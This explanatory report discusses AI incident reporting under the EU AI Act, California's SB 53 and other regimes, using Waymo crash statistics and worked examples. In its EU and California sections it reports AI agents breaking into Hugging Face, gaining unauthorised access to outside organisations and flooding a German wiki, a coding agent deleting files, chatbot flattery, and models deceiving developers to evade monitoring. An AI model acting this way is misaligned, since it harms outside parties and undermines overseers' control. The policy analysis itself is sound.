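Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should determine the phase, using the statistics as one input. They read the database's reports and identified three turning points: the first incident involving the driverless-car company Waymo in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But they already knew this history, so a fairer test would ask experts to recognise a turning point while it was happening.

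The method depends even more on judgement when nobody measures exposure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After this adjustment, the risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts. Their rules classified the following period as endemic and mitigated, but they changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had lowered the risk at a structural level. This was reasonable, but a regulator who saw only the final label might not realise that the rules had given a more reassuring one.

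### What driverless cars can show

Driverless cars have a good measure of exposure, because companies can count miles. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported US incidents almost doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

Even this result may partly reflect a change in reporting. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines* that the US road safety regulator stopped requiring companies to report many minor crashes in June 2025. They examined 736 earlier crashes and judged that 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Leaving many such crashes out of the count for half a year could explain much of the fall in the rate.

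The self-driving car company Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
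| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply about 183 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had just over 1,000. They also imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

One objection to this comparison is that Waymo raised human drivers' injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of their injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to its cars.

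Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo partly adjusts for this by leaving freeways out of the human figures and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers don't include it.

Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's record using a different method. They read companies' descriptions of each crash and counted those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This judgment is subjective, so at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

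Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This makes the injury rate a less direct measure of how well the cars drive, although fewer injuries are still a benefit.

Human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none is only weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's cars make today's roads safer, but a company's cars could beat it and still cause crashes that a careful driver would have avoided.

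Similar comparisons for other companies need mileage figures, which US law doesn't require them to publish. Only Waymo gives enough detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash instead, so it can include every company that reports crashes to the regulator, but it can't show which company crashes more often. If the companies with the best records are the most willing to publish their mileage, Waymo's results may also make driverless cars in general look safer than they are.

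For chatbots, the closest equivalent to mileage would be a regular count of risky conversations, broken down by product and age group. Companies would also have to keep their definitions the same from year to year, or publish figures under both the old and new definitions whenever they changed them. Otherwise a new classifier could look like a change in users' safety, just as a new reporting rule can look like a change in driving.

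## Reporting a serious incident in the European Union

Companies mostly decide for themselves which figures about their chatbots to publish. A legal duty to report incidents could give regulators, at least, some of the information that companies don't publish. The EU's AI Act creates two such duties, one for certain AI systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Two routes

Article 73 of the Act covers *high-risk AI systems*, which include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, some reports go instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that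 supervises general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a recent amendment expanded the office's enforcement role.

Article 55 covers *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable general models. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

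A consumer chatbot normally comes under Article 55, because the duty to report comes from the model inside it. The European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act list chatbots and AI companions among the systems whose main duty is transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model therefore usually has no reporting duty of its own under these two articles. The model's developer does have a reporting duty, but may never learn that harm occurred.

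### Did the Digital Omnibus postpone Article 73?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*).

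The amendment probably also postponed Article 73 in practice, though not formally. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, delays only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives. But the delayed sections include most of Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, and until Article 6 applies, Article 73 probably has no systems to cover. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties when it described the planned delay. A company that sells hiring software should therefore expect its reporting duty to start in December 2027.

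The National Law Review points out that the Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. But providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. The Commission also could not fine providers of general-purpose models during the duty's first year, before 2 August 2026.

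### What makes an incident serious

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) someone breaches a duty under EU law that exists to protect fundamental rights
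- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets these terms for high-risk systems. It does not cover reports about general-purpose models, for which the Commission relies on a code of practice and separate guidelines, but it helps explain a definition that both kinds of report share.

Serious harm to health includes an illness that puts someone in hospital and a psychological illness that stops them from functioning day to day, but not a slight increase in loneliness. The psychosis for which a hospital detained a Grok user in April 2025 would meet this part of the definition, though the provider would have to consider whether the chatbot contributed to it.

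A disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible to qualify, which excludes most failures. The draft's examples include damage that requires physical rebuilding and the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore. A day-long chatbot outage would not qualify, however many people it affected.

The part on fundamental rights is the only one without the word "serious", but the draft would still require a report only for significant interference on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. Grok's sexualised images of real people could qualify if making them breached an EU law that protects such rights.

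Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The price threshold is easier to apply to a machine than to personal files, which have no purchase price. The loss of the files that GPT-5.6 deleted might still count as serious damage, because the draft's criteria also include whether anyone can restore the property and how the loss affects people's livelihoods.

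A footnote in the draft adds that the seriousness of a harm should depend partly on its scale. This might cover a fault like the flattery of April 2025, but the draft doesn't say how many people must suffer small harms before those harms together count as serious.

The OECD's definition of an incident includes misuse, but the Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The Commission also accepts that harm can result from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, so it is unclear whether fraud committed with a chatbot that works as designed counts as an incident.

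### The Code of Practice

"Without undue delay" gives a provider no date. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the law, but companies may rely on it to demonstrate that they comply. OpenAI has signed it. Commitment 9 sets deadlines close to those of Article 73:

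| Type of harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

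A *widespread infringement* is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the draft guidance, the two-day deadline applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident. All these periods are upper limits, so a provider that already knows enough should report sooner.

The Code covers cybersecurity breaches, but they are not among the four results listed in Article 3(49) of the Act, and the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's. A company could therefore argue that a breach with no lasting damage is not a serious incident, even though the Code requires it to report the breach within five days.

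The deadline applies to an initial report. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and taken measures to assess and reduce the risk. The company is the first to judge whether it has met these conditions, so it has some control over when the final report is due.

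A provider can combine several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period. It need not file 1,000 reports when a common-cause failure, such as a bad update, harms 1,000 people. The number of reports is therefore no better a measure of harm than the number of entries in an incident database. The size of the affected group, which each report must describe, is more useful.

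The deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that avoided looking for harm would have fewer reports to file. The Code partly counters this incentive by requiring its signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report incidents. A signatory that never learns of a death has no deadline to meet, but it may have broken its commitment to look for incidents.

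### Near misses and admissions of guilt

Under the Code, a company does not have to report a near miss on its own to the AI Office. If a serious incident occurs, the company's report must include any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. The company must also use near misses when identifying its models' risks, and must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable.

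The regulator may therefore learn of the warning signs only after someone has been hurt. But if every near miss had to be reported, a company with a billion conversations a day could send more reports than anyone could read, and the draft guidance justifies a high threshold for that reason. Regular totals of near misses, broken down by type, would avoid both problems, but Commitment 9 does not require them.

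The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Without this assurance, a company unsure whether an event qualified would have a strong reason not to report it. The statement does not promise immunity, however, and a report could still lead the Commission to ask questions. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares the statement with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, and adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

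### Filing a report, step by step

Suppose a 19-year-old in Belgium dies by suicide on 20 February after months of conversations with a chatbot. On 1 March his sister emails screenshots to the chatbot company's support address. A reviewer finds the brother's account on 4 March and reads replies that discouraged him from confiding in his family. On 9 March the company's lawyers conclude that the case is reportable.

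Under the Code, the ten days run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the date of death. The Code does not define "aware". The ten days end on 11 March if counted from the email, or on 19 March if counted from the lawyers' conclusion. The later date would be hard to defend, because the duty also applies when a company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", and the screenshots already gave it grounds to suspect one. The safest course is to count from 1 March, which requires support staff to recognise such an email and pass it on the same day.

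**What "directly or indirectly" covers.** Under the draft guidance, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it, or probably would not have. This can hold even when another person's decision comes in between. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can be an indirect cause even if the harm also depended on the user's own decision. The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, but people confide in chatbots so often that a provider could hardly call this use unexpected.

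"Probably" is a harder test to meet. If a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by half, only a third of the suicides among them would be due to the chatbot, so the statistics alone would not show that it probably caused any particular one. The Code's "reasonable likelihood" may be easier to meet. A one-in-three chance might be enough, but the Code gives no figure. A provider that waits for proof will almost always miss the deadline.

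**What to write while the cause is unknown.** The Code asks for information to the best of the company's knowledge, and the company must record what it does not yet know. An initial report needs seven items, which in this case might look like this:

| Item | What the company could write by 11 March |
|---|---|
| Dates | Conversations from November to 19 February; death on 20 February |
| Harm and victim | Death of a user aged 19 |
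| Chain of events | What the logs show, in order; his health and circumstances outside the chat are unknown |
| Model | Each version he used, and when it changed |
| Evidence | Chat logs, screenshots and any automated warnings |
| Response | Logs and model versions saved; search for similar conversations under way |
| Recommendation to the authorities | None so far |

The company should not state whether the chatbot caused the death, because it cannot know by 11 March. It should also remove personal details where other EU law requires this.

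The next update is due by 8 April. If the company resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. That report adds a root cause analysis, which describes the model's harmful replies, the messages that led to them and any safeguard that failed. It also adds any related pattern, such as 40 other conversations in which users in danger got similar replies but came to no known harm.

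The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. As act legal points out, one would expect the form to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have one. It also has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date someone detected it and the date the company realised that it was reportable, so a regulator could see how long each step took.

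Signatories to the Code must keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. Because relevant information may be lost before a company learns of an incident, the Code also calls for record-keeping to start beforehand.

Article 73 also bars the provider of a high-risk system from altering it in a way that could affect a later search for the cause until the provider has told the authorities. The draft guidance lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. A provider that wants to roll back a dangerous version within the hour should therefore first notify the authorities and save a copy of the faulty version. Commitment 9 contains no such rule for general-purpose models, though saving a copy is just as sensible for them.

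### The German wiki

On Monday 7 September 2026, Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's digital spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report about OpenAI's agents and said it was looking into it, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). Thousands of the agents had left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, where they shared answers to test questions, among other things. Researchers had published these findings the previous Friday.

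OpenAI may not have had to report this incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares it with the categories in Article 3(49) and finds no good fit. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and messages on a dormant wiki are far from serious harm to property. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also finds no good fit with the Code's categories. OpenAI had treated the incident as *misalignment*, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend, rather than as a security breach.

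Hennis suggests that the Code's sentence about wrongdoing made it easier to file a report that the law might not require. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more about such cases, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows how OpenAI would handle a doubtful case that nobody outside the company knew about.

The activity dated from the spring, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known of it for weeks before it became public. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported it on time, because the Commission did not say when the report arrived or under which article OpenAI had filed it. The same will usually be true of other incidents, because reports under the Code go to authorities and not to the public.

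The wiki report was apparently not OpenAI's first. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story about OpenAI notifying the EU, under the AI Act, of a breach of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

That breach, not the wiki, led the Commission to send requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. It had first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information about safety, cybersecurity and copyright. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the October requests as the first test of the limits of the EU's AI rules. They concerned two incidents from the summer: during testing, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised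 access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

Neither incident involved consumer use. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers them, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. On that reading, a company's tests of an unreleased model count as research, even if they harm someone outside the company.

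Other passages support a broader reading. Article 55, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code applies to a model's whole life, including development before release, and generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the law. The answer may depend largely on whether each test used a version of a model already on the market.

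The narrow reading is odd because a developer might have to report a break-in to a company's servers by a customer's agent, but would not have to report the same break-in by its own test agent. The broad reading, however, could leave little of the research exemption for a company that already sells such models. Neither problem arises when a released chatbot harms ordinary users, because the model is clearly on the market.

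On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

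## Reporting in the United States and elsewhere, and what no rule covers

The developers of the most widely used chatbots are American, but the EU required them to report serious incidents before any US state did. California's reporting law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. The two state laws are about catastrophes, so they don't cover most of the harm a consumer chatbot is likely to do.

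### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. It applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework. The duty to report covers all frontier developers.

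They must report *critical safety incidents*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the legislature's final debate, lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
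- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

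A chatbot could therefore contribute to 60 suicides in a year without its developer having to report any of them. Each death would probably count as a separate incident, far below the threshold of 50. Encouraging a suicide is also a separate crime in California, and it is not on the list.

According to the committee's analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies deception of the developer as the only trigger left in the bill that does not require confirmed harm.

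A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it would not have required OpenAI to tell the police about the ChatGPT user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, even if the company had thought an attack was imminent.

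The reporting duty also covers only frontier models. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state encourages but does not require reports about smaller models. If a company trains one huge model but runs its free chatbot on a smaller one, it does not have to report incidents with the chatbot, even though the chatbot may have far more users.

### What happens to a Californian report

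Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal. Members of the public can also use the portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers use it to submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models.

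The law requires the portal to collect only four things about an incident: its date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU's Code of Practice asks for much more. A developer in California that learns more after reporting may amend its report but does not have to. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, conclude that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

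The public gets much less, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents. CalMatters points out that the summary won't reveal which models were involved.

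If the first summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether none happened, none met the definition, or developers failed to report them. A count of events that fell just short of the definition would help readers tell which, but the law does not require one.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause, quoted in full in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), applies only to large developers.

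Outsiders can't easily tell whether California is enforcing SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Fortune (2026) reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how uncertain the definition is. Nobody was hurt, so the only part of the definition that could plausibly apply was deception of the developer. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test of hacking, not one designed to provoke deception. Someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said it was unclear whether the attack was reportable, according to Lost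 Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

After the discovery of OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, said that US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

### New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 243

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, in December 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final text, amended in 2026, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version tied the safety incidents that had to be reported to a much higher level of harm: 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

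RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Developers will therefore report the same few events sooner. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53.

California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, is a separate law for *companion chatbots*, which give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Since 1 January 2026, their operators have had to follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data.

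This will be the first regular public count of its kind, but it counts the chatbot's referrals, not what happened to the users. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users in danger, and one's chatbot refers 90% of them to a crisis service while the other's refers 30%. The first would report 9,000 referrals and the second 3,000, so the worse product would seem to have fewer users in danger. If a chatbot discusses methods of suicide with a teenager and never mentions a helpline, the conversation adds nothing to the total.

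Publishing the number of users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts alongside the number of referrals would show the difference. The first number would still depend on how well each company's software recognises those signs.

### Rules in other countries

For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of jurisdictions that are not home to a frontier developer, including the EU but not the United States or China. Of their 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 were provisions that require or recommend some kind of report. For the other 78, the researchers had looked for a rule and found none.

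These are counts of records rather than countries. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no reporting duty at all.

Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty is enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Nineteen of the 27 provisions name no consequence for failing to report, and only three give both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in the EU's AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report adverse events with generative AI. SB 53 would meet all four requirements, even though it covers very little.

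No mapped jurisdiction outside the EU currently legally requires AI providers to report serious incidents. Brazil's general AI bill would do so, but the legislature has been considering it for more than three years. India has five reporting provisions, the most outside the EU, but none applies to the company that built the model. Two are guidelines from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, that set a six-hour reporting deadline.

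**South Korea** has a binding AI law that sets duties for the developers of very large models, but neither the law nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting incidents. The only reporting provision is in guidelines for the financial sector, which ask companies to report immediately if an AI incident has become, or might become, a risk to the whole financial system. The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty. In mid-2026, the government was consulting on a further notice for operators of very large models, which may fill part of the gap.

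**Japan** has no binding AI reporting law. Its two reporting provisions concern AI that the government buys. One applies to public bodies and the other to their suppliers, so neither covers an incident involving an ordinary consumer.

**China** regulates content more than incidents. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues may have left this requirement out because it applies to forbidden output whether or not anyone was harmed. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report the more serious ones. Those rules cover outages, leaked data and financial losses, not what a chatbot tells a user.

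Using an existing channel in this way helps because regulators already know the companies and have powers over them. But a channel built for data breaches or suspicious payments still requires reports only of those events, so an AI incident that involves neither can pass unnoticed however much harm it does. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority found a simple remedy by telling companies to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes through the system they already used.

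### The OECD's common format

Even where reports exist, officials in different countries may be unable to compare them. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident. They cover:

- what happened, when and where
- the type and severity of the harm, and who suffered it
- the industry and the purpose for which someone was using the system
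- the data, the model, its task and how independently it acted

Most of the criteria are optional, so a victim or journalist can submit a report without technical knowledge. The framework uses the OECD's own definition of an incident, and the OECD intends the framework as a benchmark for all countries and industries.

The format creates no duty to report. It would improve a system like California's, where two developers could describe similar incidents in a few sentences each and leave out different facts. But it relies on companies to provide the most useful details, such as how many people used the faulty version, and they may have no obligation to do so.

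### Four incidents under six sets of rules

The following table applies these rules to four invented incidents, all involving a large developer's frontier model:

- A 16-year-old dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.
- A faulty update makes a chatbot flatter hundreds of millions of users for four days, with no documented injury.
- An image generator produces hundreds of thousands of sexualised images of real adults without their consent.
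- A coding agent permanently deletes the files of 300 customers.

| Rules | Suicide | Faulty update | Sexualised images | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, within 10 days, if the model's involvement is reasonably likely | No, because none of the listed harms occurred | Probably, within 15 days, if it breached EU law protecting fundamental rights | Perhaps, within 15 days, if the loss is serious harm to property |
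| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE from 2027 | No, because it is one death without a loss of control | No, because nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer | No, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury | No, because the damage is far below $1 billion |
| California's SB 243 | Only as part of a yearly total, and only if the chatbot made a crisis referral | No, because it counts only crisis referrals | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
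| China's AI content and cybersecurity rules | Only if the replies were illegal content | No, unless the replies were illegal content | Yes, as illegal content | Perhaps, if the loss is large enough to be a reportable cybersecurity incident |
| South Korea | No, because the AI law has no reporting channel | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Voluntary, and only if a financial company is affected and the risk could spread |
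| Japan | No, because the rules cover only government use | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Only if the customer is a public body |

The faulty update goes unreported everywhere, although it reaches by far the most people. Nearly all these rules apply only when someone can identify an injury, a breach of law or a loss, and slight harm to hundreds of millions of people involves none that anyone can identify. If the update contributed to a death, the EU might receive a report about that death, but probably only after the company had withdrawn the update.

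The suicide is reportable in the EU but not in California, where many of the developers are based. Californian officials would probably learn of it from a lawsuit or a newspaper. The state would not receive a report of the images either. If some showed children, US federal law would require the company to report those to a national clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Those reports help investigators find offenders and victims, but they are not designed for alerting safety regulators to faults in a popular image generator.

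At $10,000 per customer, losses from the deleted files would reach SB 53's threshold only if a single incident affected more than 100,000 customers. The deletion would also have to count as one of the kinds of conduct the law lists, such as evading the user's control.

Combining many small reports could reveal a common-cause failure, but the rules rarely provide for this. Each provider reports on its own model, and Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining reports from different companies and looking for shared faults. Some financial regulators already require a bank to group its technical failures and look for a common cause, and AI rules could copy this approach.

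### Should companies report every incident and near miss?

A broader duty that covered near misses would give regulators warning before someone is hurt. Suppose a fault causes an average of one serious injury and 100 near misses a month. If the fault becomes twice as common, both averages double. A regulator would learn little from one month with two injuries, because about 26% of months would have two or more even if the fault had not become more common. But 200 near misses would be strong evidence of a change, because chance alone would rarely take the number above 130. This works only if near misses and injuries have the same causes, which someone would have to check for each type of harm.

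Some dangers also leave no time to wait for confirmed harm. If a model gives someone usable help with a biological weapon, its developer may see the conversation but not what the person does next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* argues for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the warning and its result.

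Current rules leave such decisions mostly to the companies. None of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped creates a binding duty to report near misses. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies come closest, because they call for a report even when there is only a concern that an incident may occur. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates national reporting systems partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses.

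Voluntary disclosure fills only part of the gap. On 16 September 2026, soon after the wiki incident became public, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. The reports give outsiders details that SB 53 would have kept confidential. But OpenAI decides which cases to disclose, and other companies don't have to do the same. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who studies the transparency of AI companies, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his group had examined regularly reported incidents.

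As in the EU, the main argument against reporting everything is the volume of reports. If one conversation in 100,000 were a near miss, a chatbot with a billion conversations a day would produce 10,000 reports daily. At half an hour per report, one company's reports would take about 875 full-time officials to read. Many reports would contain private conversations, and the few that mattered would be easy to miss.

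The cost to small companies is another concern. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, said the staff and technology this required could become a "moat" protecting established companies from new competitors, though he accepted that the safety protections might still be necessary. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that young companies often could not absorb such costs.

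This objection is weak against SB 53, since a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can usually afford to write incident reports. It is much stronger against a duty on every start-up that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. Such a start-up could pass complaints to the model's developer, which would then have to report them.

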